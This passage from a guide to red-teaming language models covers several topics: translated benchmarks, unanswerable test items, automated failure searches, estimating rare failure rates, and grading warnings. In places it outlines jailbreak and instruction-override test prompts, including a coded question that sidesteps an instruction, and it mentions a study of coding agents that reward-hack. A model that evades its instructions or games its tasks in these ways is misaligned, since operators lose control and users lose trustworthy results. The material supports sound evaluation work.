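or 87.4%. It appears to get 12.6% of the questions wrong, and about 60% of those "errors" are correct answers to the questions it actually received.

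Mistranslated questions are a particular problem for tests of confidence, because a model that is rightly sure of its answer to one will seem to have failed confidently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, put the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions to models in five languages. When GPT-4o used strong expressions of certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The Mandarin, French and German versions were machine translations, and only the Japanese one had been checked by hand, so translation errors might explain some of the difference.

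Automatic checks can catch many such errors. For a set of benchmarks in Indian languages, *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports that a model acting as judge accepted 89.8% of the translated items at the first attempt. After corrections, the number of items with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170. But the same judging procedure approved the corrections, so any type of error it can't recognise would remain. Thellmann and colleagues found that even the best automatic marker, GPT-5.2, agreed only moderately with professional translators.

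### Collecting rare cases and writing new ones

Inputs taken from a service's logs or an archive are more realistic than altered benchmark questions. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, used archived recordings of people with aphasia. Such inputs usually come without an answer key or a familiar version to compare against. Experts can supply the key, and testers can often create the familiar version, for example by translating a Tagalog request into English. To estimate how often the model fails, testers need to draw cases at random from the rare category. Complaints are useful for finding failures, but they would inflate the estimate because they contain far more failures than ordinary use does.

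People who know a language or profession well can also write new items, which is slower but covers subjects that no English benchmark does. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages. They sampled passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, discarded topics that were well known worldwide, and had native speakers write questions with one short answer. Translators then put the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages.

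This gives four groups of questions for each language. For Bengali, these are questions from Bengali sources and questions from English sources, each asked in both languages. Comparing the two versions of the questions from Bengali sources isolates the effect of the language. On average over the languages, Llama 3.1 405B scored about 6 points higher on local questions in the local language than in English, so the less common language was sometimes an advantage.

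Scores on local questions and questions translated from English differed by up to 22 points for some languages, but the models' ranking didn't change. A test that uses only translated questions may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but misleading about which languages need work. Machine translation also lowered every model's average score by 2% to 34% relative to human translation.

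That study tested models from early 2025 or before, so its design is now more useful than its scores. It also drew on popular Wikipedia pages, which are an odd source of obscure facts even when the topics are local. A red team that wanted rarer material could apply the same procedure to less-visited pages.

Language models can write questions much more cheaply, but these may be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo produce new versions of two reading tests. After much work on the prompts, 73% of its questions for one test and 89% for the other met the original guidelines. Researchers generally preferred the model's edits of passages to human ones, but the models under test scored lower on the human edits and ranked in a different order. Tests of obscure knowledge probably face an additional problem, because a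 model asked to write about little-known villages will tend to choose ones it has read about, and the questions may stay close to what other models know.

### Making unanswerable twins

An unanswerable twin is a version of an answerable question that lacks a necessary fact, as in the museum example, or contains a false premise, such as a second tour that never took place. The correct response differs between the two versions, so they are not strictly a matched pair, but they should still be as similar as possible. A model that answers both or declines both has not detected the flaw.

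The closest established method is the contrast set, a group of slightly different items whose correct answers differ. In an example from Gill and colleagues, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions but spares his guitar and car. In an edited version of the passage, the guitar burns too. A model asked whether he could use the guitar after the fire should give a different answer for each passage.

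Scoring each group as a whole reveals guesses that item-by-item scoring would reward. On one of the two reading tests, Llama-3.3-70B answered 78.8% of the original questions correctly but got every version right in only 48.5% of the groups. For people, the figures were 91.9% and 81.6%. These questions weren't chosen for being rare, so the result supports the scoring method but doesn't show how models handle unfamiliar inputs.

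Testers have to make sure nobody can answer the twin. If the museum is real and its website gives the length of the tour, a model may know the missing figure and answer correctly. Testers should therefore search for the answer and check that the rest of the question doesn't give it away.

Invented names are a quick way to write unanswerable questions, but they can make the task too easy. A model may decline a question about an invented town because the name matches nothing it has seen, yet make up a plausible founding date for a real village whose name it recognises from a handful of documents. Declining questions about invented towns therefore doesn't show that a model will decline questions about real ones that it can't answer correctly. A test should include both real and invented places, with similar names, and someone should check that the invented names don't belong to real places.

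### Checking the answer key

The answer key is harder to get right for rare subjects because fewer people can spot a mistake. *MultiLoKo* used two rounds of checks. Reviewers from a second company first looked for questions that broke the instructions and fixed or replaced them. Two people who hadn't written the question then answered it independently. Hupkes and Bogoychev dropped a question if either person thought the original answer was wrong, or gave a different one because the wording was ambiguous. They also added equivalent answers, such as "four" for "4". If everyone consults the same source, they will all copy its mistakes, so it is worth checking at least a sample of answers against a second source.

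Native speakers should work from the original text, not only an English translation. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), annotators in languages other than English started with labels a colleague had given machine-translated responses. They sometimes changed those labels after reading the originals, which suggests that the translation had changed how the responses came across.

Ambiguous questions can remain in a well-known test for years. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 English problems in MGSM. One had asked for the time needed to peel and cut some potatoes but didn't specify minutes or seconds. Another had left it unclear whether to count both the first and last years of a man's holidays, which changes the total. If testers remove an ambiguous item, they should remove every version of it, or the familiar and unfamiliar sets will no longer match.

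Red teams also shouldn't use models' results to decide which items are bad. Peter and colleagues looked for errors in questions that most strong models got wrong, then retranslated or reworded those questions until models could solve them. This is reasonable for cleaning a test that models can nearly solve in full, but a red team that did the same could edit away the failures it was looking for. People should judge the doubtful items without seeing the models' results, and they should also check a random sample of the items that models answered correctly.

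Unanswerable questions need controls, which are similar questions that the model should be able to answer, so that it loses points when it wrongly declines to answer. Controls can also show whether the model lacks knowledge or didn't understand the question. If a model can't say when a village chapel was built, testers can ask again in the same language and include a passage that contains the date. A second failure suggests that the language or the format is the problem.

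Free-form answers in a weakly supported language can also mislead, because a model may know the answer but fail to express it. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoided this by comparing the probabilities a model gave to fixed options. With this method, poor grammar doesn't affect the score, but the test can't show whether the model would have warned the user in a written answer.

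### A joint exercise in ten languages

Vij and colleagues describe a joint exercise run in 2025 by AI safety institutes and similar government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, would respond safely to risky requests in ten languages. The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes used people and machines to produce more than 6,000 new translations, which native speakers checked. Some languages received only part of the set, such as Cantonese, which had 148 prompts.

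Singapore's institute ran the tests, a third model judged the responses, and people at the participating institutes reviewed them. The human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of responses from one model and 73.7% from the other acceptable. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English. The report treats these figures as indicative because nearly all come from a single run and most languages had few reviewers.

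The matched prompts let reviewers examine pairs in which only one response, either the English one or its counterpart, was acceptable. They attributed over 80% of these mismatches to real differences between the responses rather than inconsistent human judgement. But a safe response didn't always show that a safeguard had worked. In one French test, the model was told not to discuss space travel and then received a coded question about the first crewed Moon landing. Its response counted as acceptable only because it misread the code as a question about the world's largest country.

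When tested in Cantonese, one model replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for unusual cases during the exercise, and the report recommends further labels for responses that are off topic, meaningless or in mixed languages.

Judging was the weakest part. The human reviewers disagreed with the judge model on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The judge often passed responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start. In one case, it flagged a Farsi story about an armed man called Perto for endorsing illegal weapons, but not the English version, in which he was called Caleb. Because the name and the language both changed, this one pair can't show which made the difference.

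An error rate this high can hide the effect a test is meant to measure. If a judge is wrong about 15% of Telugu responses and 3% of English ones, it could create or conceal a gap of 12 points or more, depending on the direction of its mistakes. Testers should have people grade a random sample in every language and report the judge's errors separately for each.

Local law also affected the answer key. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewer, who was judging responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the request no longer tested misuse. Native speakers would be most useful if they could help choose the prompts before the test begins. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) similarly criticises the exercise because Kenya's team reviewed the Kiswahili responses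 and wrote the analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test.

### A medical exercise written by clinicians

In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians write 1,500 medical scenarios, then tested 11 models on a random selection of 690. The scenarios covered nine areas, from clinical accuracy to privacy, and many contained a deliberate complication, such as missing context, conflicting details or a change in the patient's demographics. They tested difficult situations more than rare ones, but specialists could use the same method for rare diseases or unusual equipment.

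Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. GPT-5 scored every response first, including its own, and people reviewed 760 of the roughly 7,600. Most of their corrections concerned critical situations such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions. GPT-5 had tended to overrate sympathetic responses that left out a necessary safety step. All the authors work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

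Larger teams aren't necessarily more expert. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians from 14 specialties checked questions and answers for relevance, correctness and completeness, and a panel settled disputes. But 90% of the physicians were residents, about half of them in their first or second year. An answer key for questions about a rare disease would need at least two people who have treated it.

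## Automated search for failures and estimates of how common they are

A red team can write and check at most a few thousand test items by hand. In an automated search, a language model writes the questions, basing new ones on the results so far. This finds many failures with little human effort, but it doesn't show how common they are, which requires a sample from a known mix of inputs.

### The search loop

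In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a search system and ran it on 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The search starts from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong, then repeats the first five steps below until it reaches a limit on questions or failures.

1. **Propose an item.** A generator model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes a new question. It either picks a subject the search hasn't covered or varies an earlier question.
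2. **Verify the answer.** The generator can search the web and run Python code to establish the correct answer. The system uses only questions that have one.
3. **Query the model under test.**
4. **Record the outcome.** GPT-5.2 compares the response with the correct answer, and the system stores the question, both answers and the verdict.
5. **Choose where to look next.** The system favours questions whose variations have often led to failures, but also returns to ones it has hardly explored.
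6. **Group the failures.** When the search ends, the system sorts the failures by the kind of mistake.

To find a new subject, the system clusters all the questions so far with an embedding model, shows the generator a typical question from each cluster, and asks for something different. Huang and colleagues call such subjects "under-represented", meaning that the search has rarely covered them, though they may be common in the training data. Photosynthesis would count as under-represented if the search had covered only law and history. A red team looking for inputs that are rare in the training data would have to start from rare material, or discard proposals that are familiar by some measure, such as corpus counts.

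For the fifth step, the system stores the questions as a tree in which each new question branches off the one it came from. At each fork it gives every branch v a score and follows the highest:

score(v) = E/n + β × √(ln N / n).

Here n is the number of new questions the branch has produced, E is the number of those the model got wrong, and N is the number produced from the whole fork. Suppose N is 100, branch A has produced 40 questions with 20 failures, and branch B has produced 4 questions with 1 failure. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67 and B scores 0.25 + 0.54 = 0.79, so the search picks B even though its failure rate is lower. With β = 0.1, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.36, so the search picks A. The search uses the same rule to choose between looking for new subjects and varying old questions. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

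The system has a language model describe each mistake, then clusters the questions and descriptions together, because grouping by subject alone would put a misread chemistry question and an arithmetic error in chemistry in the same group. From each cluster, it takes a few typical failures and a few at the edge, and pairs each edge case with the most similar question the model under test got right. A language model uses these to describe the weakness. For example, if the model under test miscounts the days between two dates in a leap year but correctly answers a nearly identical question about an ordinary year, the pair suggests that the weakness is with leap years rather than dates in general.

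For Llama-3.1-8B, this produced 19 groups, compared with 4 from its failures on existing benchmarks. Both sets contained about 240 grouped failures, so the extra groups don't come from having more failures to sort. Depending on the model, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no group. Some of these may be isolated mistakes, and others may belong to weaknesses that the search found only once.

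ProbeLLM records only whether an answer is right, so it counts confident failures and flagged failures the same way. A red team studying warnings should store the full response and record whether it contained a warning.

### Searching by similarity and by map

Song and colleagues developed SEA (stochastic error ascent), which searches a fixed body of text instead of inventing subjects. They used 28.8 million paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. The search starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes and rewords questions about each paragraph, which becomes a "source error" if the model under test gets more than half of its 25 questions wrong. Each later round takes 40 paragraphs from those most similar to the source errors. The search drops a source if the paragraphs it leads to are easier.

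The paper reports that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as a rival method called Automated Capability Discovery. For the seven models in that comparison, SEA found between 203 and 335 source errors, and the rival found between 3 and 13 failed tasks. The ratio is hard to interpret because a source error is a paragraph with many wrong answers, which isn't the same unit as a failed task. The paper also reports that SEA found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, a method that builds benchmarks from Wikipedia pages. With equal numbers of questions, the models got an average of 38% of SEA's wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's, a ratio of about 1.27. This comparison is fairer, and the gain is modest. SEA also cost much less per error, at $0.006 compared with $0.054 for AutoBencher.

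Searching near known errors works well when failures cluster, but it can miss an isolated weakness in a subject that the first 40 paragraphs didn't touch. Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, try to reduce this risk with a map of likely failures that also shows how uncertain each part is. They build it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts untested points from nearby tested ones, with less certainty further away. A language model chooses tests from a fixed menu of features, but on a set share of steps the map overrides its choice.

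They tried this on classifiers for coloured digits, after removing every 7, every cyan digit, or ten random combinations of digit and colour from the training data. The search did much better when the missing items followed a pattern than when they were random. Without the overrides, it finished sooner but could miss failures unrelated to those it had already found. They also tested a system that detects aircraft in video, with 1,440 combinations of weather, season, background and similar features. They didn't test language models. The method also requires someone to write the menu first, which is harder when nobody knows how the troublesome inputs are unusual.

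### Why a search's failure share is not a failure rate

In the ProbeLLM experiments, the models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong. These figures measure how productive the search was, but they are a poor guide to how often a user would encounter a failure, because the search kept returning to areas where it had already found failures.

In an invented example, a pool of 10,000 questions includes 160 about medieval coins. A model gets 100 of those wrong and everything else right, so its failure rate on the pool is 1%. A search that finds the coin questions early might test 150 of them and 50 questions about other subjects. The model would get about 94 of the coin questions wrong, so it would fail on 47% of the questions tested.

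The share of questions a model fails also depends on the search method. Huang and colleagues ran three methods against Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the same set of programming problems. The model failed 90% of the questions from ProbeLLM, 46% of those from AutoDetect and 38% of those from PAIR. The paper also reports a "final attack success rate" of 95% for PAIR on the same problems, so even one method's result varies with the definition of success. In Song and colleagues' tests, error rates rose as the search went on, so stopping earlier would have lowered the rate for every model.

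Comparing models by these shares is also unreliable, because each model receives different questions. Giving every model the questions that a search selected against one of them creates another bias, because the results depend on which model the search targeted. Song and colleagues found that most models did well on the questions SEA had selected against GPT-4o but struggled on those selected against DeepSeek-V3.

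Testers can deliberately include many rare inputs and still estimate a failure rate, as long as they know how common each kind of input is in use. Suppose 90% of requests are about common subjects, 9% about less common ones and 1% about rare ones, and the testers draw 300 at random from each group.

| Group | Share of use | Failures in 300 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 6 | 2% |
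| Less common | 9% | 30 | 10% |
| Rare | 1% | 120 | 40% |

The model fails on 156 of the 900 questions, or 17%. Weighting each group by its share of use gives

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.031,

or 3.1%. A search like ProbeLLM or SEA offers no such correction, because nobody knows how likely an ordinary user would be to ask the questions it wrote.

The same bias affects estimates of how often the model flags its failures. If a search finds 100 failures and the model flagged 20 of them, the flagged share among all its failures could be quite different from 20%. A red team can still use the search to find weak areas, then draw new questions at random from each area to measure the failure rate and the share of failures the model flags.

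### What a clean random sample shows

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit after a clean result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass such a test about one time in 20.

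| Random trials | 95% upper limit after no failures | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

A test of 1,000 trials would miss a 1-in-10,000 failure about nine times out of ten. The same failure would occur about 100 times in a million uses.

A test that finds no failures is more informative about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should shift the odds between two possible failure rates, one half the other. With 520 trials, it multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size can support useful claims about failures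 that occur around 1% of the time, but not about those that occur once in 10,000 uses.

All of this assumes independent trials. Questions written from one template tend to succeed or fail together, and Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 300 questions come from 30 templates, with ten questions each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The test is then worth roughly 158 independent questions, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for the final figure. Asking three questions 100 times each would be a more extreme case. It produces 300 responses but very little information about unfamiliar questions in general.

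An upper limit on the failure rate also applies only to the mix of inputs tested. If a model answers 300 questions about French villages without failing, that doesn't limit how often it might fail on Maltese tax law, unless there is some reason to expect the two failure rates to be similar.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Random sampling takes many trials when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 100,000 trials to see ten failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that concentrates on failures, as a search does, but also keeps track of their probability. The researchers applied it to responses that run to 20,000 tokens or more and to those that repeat themselves endlessly. These faults waste computing power, and the study didn't test for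 wrong answers.

1. **Fix the distribution of inputs.** The method draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small open model, and the nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt. The same numbers always give the same prompt, so every prompt has a definite probability.
2. **Take a random sample.** The testers send 200 such prompts to the model. If at least 20 responses reach the target length, they report that share and stop.
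3. **Set an easier threshold.** Otherwise, they extend the sample to 1,000 and keep the 100 longest responses. The shortest of those marks a length that about 10% of prompts reach.
4. **Sample beyond that threshold.** They make small random changes to the numbers behind the 100 prompts and reject any change that takes the response back below the threshold. The changes follow rules that preserve the prompts' relative probabilities. After 900 more queries, they have 1,000 prompts from the top 10%.
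5. **Repeat and multiply.** They raise the threshold in the same way until at least a tenth of the current set reaches the target. The shares from all the stages, multiplied together, give the estimate.

With GPT-OSS-20B, the first threshold was 1,425 tokens. Among the next 1,000 prompts, 18.2% produced 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimate after 1,900 queries was 0.1 × 18.2%, or 1.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort needed three intermediate thresholds. The estimate after 3,700 queries was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335, about 1 in 3,000. The same number of random queries would have produced about one such response.

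The method needs a scale of severity because it uses intermediate thresholds to track progress toward a failure. Response length provides such a scale, but a right-or-wrong verdict has no intermediate values. To search for wrong answers, red teams could perhaps use the share of repeated attempts that are wrong, though each prompt would then take many queries.

The choice of inputs is a bigger obstacle. RARETRAP's prompts are strings of separately chosen tokens, unlike anything most people would type, and the results depend heavily on how it builds them. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the estimated probability of an over-long response was 54.5% with prompts from the model's own embedding space and 0.93% with prompts from that of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the estimates as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models on the same prompts, and say the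 estimates don't show how common the behaviour is in use. The method agreed closely with direct random sampling in the four cases they checked, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a model that picks its words partly at random fails on a given prompt. In their main example, a model that should write code to compare two secret passwords safely very occasionally writes an unsafe comparison. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failures, which is not enough to estimate the failure rate.

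Their method requires the model from before and after the training that made the failure rare. They reverse the change this training made to the token probabilities and keep going in that direction until failures become common. In one batch from the distorted model, 124 of 1,024 responses failed. They use the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the distortion shrinks, then extend that trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale to estimate the undistorted model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method needs full token probabilities from both versions, so developers can use it on their own models but outside red teams usually can't.

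Researchers also forecast failures at a scale nobody has tested. Eshra and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anthropic researchers that extrapolates to extreme outcomes. It forecasts that severe behaviours too rare to stand out in testing may become important at the number of queries a deployed model receives. As with ALE's straight line, the forecast depends on a trend continuing beyond the data.

### Choosing which prompts to test again

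Sampling a single response may also miss a failure because the model's answers vary. If a prompt leads to a failure 2% of the time, five responses will contain no failures about 90% of the time, and 150 responses will contain none about 5% of the time.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) collected 5 responses from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of requests that break safety policies, and later collected another 150 per prompt. The share of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate but missed about half of the prompts that could cause a failure.

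Sampling every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so they tested whether the first five responses could help predict which other prompts would fail. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of prompts and ranked the 4,923 that had produced no failures so far. On further testing, 40.8% of the top tenth produced a failure, compared with 16.0% of the whole group, or 2.54 times the rate. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did nearly as well, at 2.40 times, and is simple enough for most red teams to copy. Picking the longest prompts first did worse than chance for Qwen. The gain was smaller for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, at 1.87 times. They did not select any of the prompts for being unfamiliar.

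Errors by the judge model may have inflated the number of hidden failures. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 sampled responses. Even a small error rate can matter when a prompt is tested many times. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, a prompt that never causes a failure still has a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 responses. People should check the flagged responses before a red team counts the prompt as a failure.

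### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examine reported success rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the test measures each one accurately.

Published comparisons often fail on the first count. In one, a method got 392 attempts at each request and succeeded if any of them worked, while its rival got a single attempt. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would still succeed at least once about 98% of the time. In a test that sent Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 attempts at a high randomness setting. The same mistake is easy to make when measuring factual errors. If a model answers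 a question wrongly 10% of the time, a test that samples ten responses and counts any error will record a failure about 65% of the time.

Differences in marking can create a gap between two equally reliable models. If the true failure rate is α, the measured rate is on average

(share of real failures caught) × α + (share of correct responses wrongly marked) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. Judge errors distort the measured rate more when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly marks 2% of correct responses as failures would produce a measured rate of 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the responses it marked as failures would be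 correct. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model as well as each language.

Kaur also warns that an expert tester who asks 100 questions, each based on the last answer, has completed one trial, not 100. To interpret a clean result from such a campaign, meaning no failures found, testers need to know how often the campaign finds a weakness that exists and how often it reports a failure in an acceptable model. They can measure the first rate by running the campaign on a model with a known weakness, much as Martin and colleagues did with their missing digits. Suppose a campaign reports a failure in 90% of weak models. If it also does so in 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it does so in 85% of acceptable ones, the factor is only 1.5.

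### What to report

Developers often leave out the details readers need to work out how common failures are. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even that result, 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, was ambiguous, because Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

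The invented result below is for a random sample.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs and how the testers chose them | 300 towns drawn at random from all those with 1 to 50 mentions in an open corpus |
| Model and settings | Model version, test date and temperature; no web search |
| Unit of one trial | One question about one town, with one response |
| Definition of a failure | A wrong founding year with no warning |
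| Count | 12 failures in 300 trials |
| Rate and 95% interval | 4%, from about 2% to 7% |
| Marking errors | People regraded 100 responses and changed two verdicts |

This evidence supports a claim about founding dates of little-known towns, but not about obscure subjects in general or the share of all users' questions that the model gets wrong.

When testers report results from a search, they should describe the starting questions, the rule for choosing each new question, the budget, and when the search stopped. They can then list the kinds of failure the search found, with examples that others can reproduce. If they also give the share of questions the model failed, they should call it the search's yield.

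## Sorting responses into quiet, confident and flagged failures

A result such as "12 wrong founding years with no warning in 300 trials" depends on what graders count as a right answer and as a warning. Many responses are only partly right, or warn about something other than the mistake, so graders need a written procedure.

### Coding one response

The grader has the question, the answer key and the full response, and works through five questions in order.

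1. Is the final answer right? For an unanswerable item, the right response is to say that it can't be answered. If the model corrected itself along the way, the grader judges the last answer and notes the recovery.
2. Is anything missing? A response that leaves out part of the task is a failure even if the rest is right. A right and complete response is a false alarm if it casts doubt on the answer, and a success otherwise.
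3. Does a failed response contain a warning? Expressions of doubt, refusals and notes that something is missing all count. If there is none, skip to question 5.
4. Does the warning point at the actual error? If it does, this is a flagged failure. If it doesn't, the error counts as unflagged.
5. Does the response claim certainty, for example with "definitely" or a high stated probability? If so, it is a confident failure, and if not, a quiet one.

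Suppose the question about the small-town library also asks who designed the building. The model replies: "The library opened in 1913. Opening hours may have changed, so check before you visit." The year is wrong, the architect is missing, and the only warning is about the opening hours. The response doesn't claim certainty, so it is a quiet failure. A grader who only searched for words like "may" and "check" would have called it flagged.

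*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) applies a similar rule to coding agents working on programming problems with known defects. A judge model compares the agent's complaint with the confirmed defect. Complaints about a different aspect of the problem don't count, nor do general remarks that the problem is difficult. This strictness makes sense for long responses, where a user given a vague warning still has to search for the error. But if the whole answer is a single date, "I'm not sure" is specific enough.

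When a model refuses with "I don't know", the grader can't tell whether it would have been right, so the tester asks again for a best guess. The refusal counts as a flagged failure if the guess is wrong and as a false alarm if it is right.

### What other studies call "silent"

Many papers describe failures as "silent", but the word can cover quiet or confident failures, or both. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a silent failure if the model's internal activations score at least 0.65 for consistency. The paper treats that score as confidence, so its silent failures are closer to confident ones.

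Other papers call a failure silent when software doesn't detect it. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), which had small models turn customers' orders into structured data, counts an output as silently wrong if a program can read it but the content is incorrect. Pandey and Singh's *Failure Atlas* (2026) calls a failure silent if the server reports success and passes its health checks while the content is corrupted. Neither definition depends on whether the model expressed doubt.

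In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classes 53% of 36 public incidents as quiet failures, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) even has a category for correct answers whose reasoning is skipped or can't be checked.

Rates of "silent failure" from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. They can also change with the output format. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, a small Qwen model got 10.3% of orders silently wrong in one format and 4.5% in another. The second format produced unreadable output more often, but those failures were visible. The second format also led to far fewer undetected mistakes with negation, such as losing the "no" in "no onions".

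### Running every item twice

Testers should put each item to the model twice, in separate conversations. The first run presents the item alone and shows whether an ordinary user would see an unprompted warning. The second also asks how confident the model is and shows whether it reports doubt when asked. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), evaluations have generally looked at hedging, stated confidence and abstention in isolation, so they can't show how these differ for the same question.

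*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) contains two prompts that testers could adapt. The first instructs the model to give a full answer in at most one sentence, and the second adds an instruction to hedge if it is uncertain. Testers could instead ask for a probability from 0 to 100, which is easier to score but further from how people normally use a chatbot.

For a wrong answer, the two runs can combine in four ways.

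| Plain run | When asked | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Doubt | The user learns about the doubt without having to ask |
| No warning | Doubt | The model can report doubt, but its ordinary answers leave it out |
| Warning | No doubt | The warning may be a stock phrase, or the request changed the response |
| No warning | No doubt | Nothing in the model's words would alert the user, so a check must come from elsewhere |

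The second combination is the easiest to fix, because a developer could change the instructions or have the product ask the model for its confidence every time. But this only helps if the model reports doubt less often about its right answers than about its wrong ones.

Asking for confidence can also change the answer, so testers should compare the two runs only on items where the model gave the same wrong answer in both. They could instead ask "How sure are you?" after the plain answer. This keeps the answer fixed, but the question may suggest that something is wrong. If the model then admits a mistake, this doesn't count as recovery, because the tester's question prompted it.

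Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, show why the plain run is necessary. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without its main subject, and recorded whether the models hedged without being asked to. The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The share of wrong answers with no hedge ranged from 61% to 83% across the models.

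When a question didn't name its subject, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?", the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They mentioned the missing context or said which subject they had assumed in only 27 of their 471 attempted answers. The questions came from standard benchmarks and were not selected for rarity, so we shouldn't apply these rates to unfamiliar inputs. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging, so a red team should use the real product's instructions.

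### Signatures to look for

Some failures are easy to miss because the response is fluent and looks complete. The examples in this table are invented.

| Signature | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped part of the task | The user asks for five translations and gets four | Count the parts requested and delivered |
| Wrong language | A question in Slovak gets a reply in Czech | Have a speaker check, since detectors confuse related languages |
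| Common case in place of the rare one | A question about Paris, Texas, gets the population of Paris, France | See whether the answer fits a better-known namesake |
| Invented detail | A summary names a sponsor that the document never mentions | Trace every name and figure to the source |
| Code that runs but does the wrong thing | A program meant to sort dates sorts them as text | Run it on cases with known results |
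| Tool error turned into a story | A failed search becomes a report that nothing happened today | Compare the response with the tool's log |

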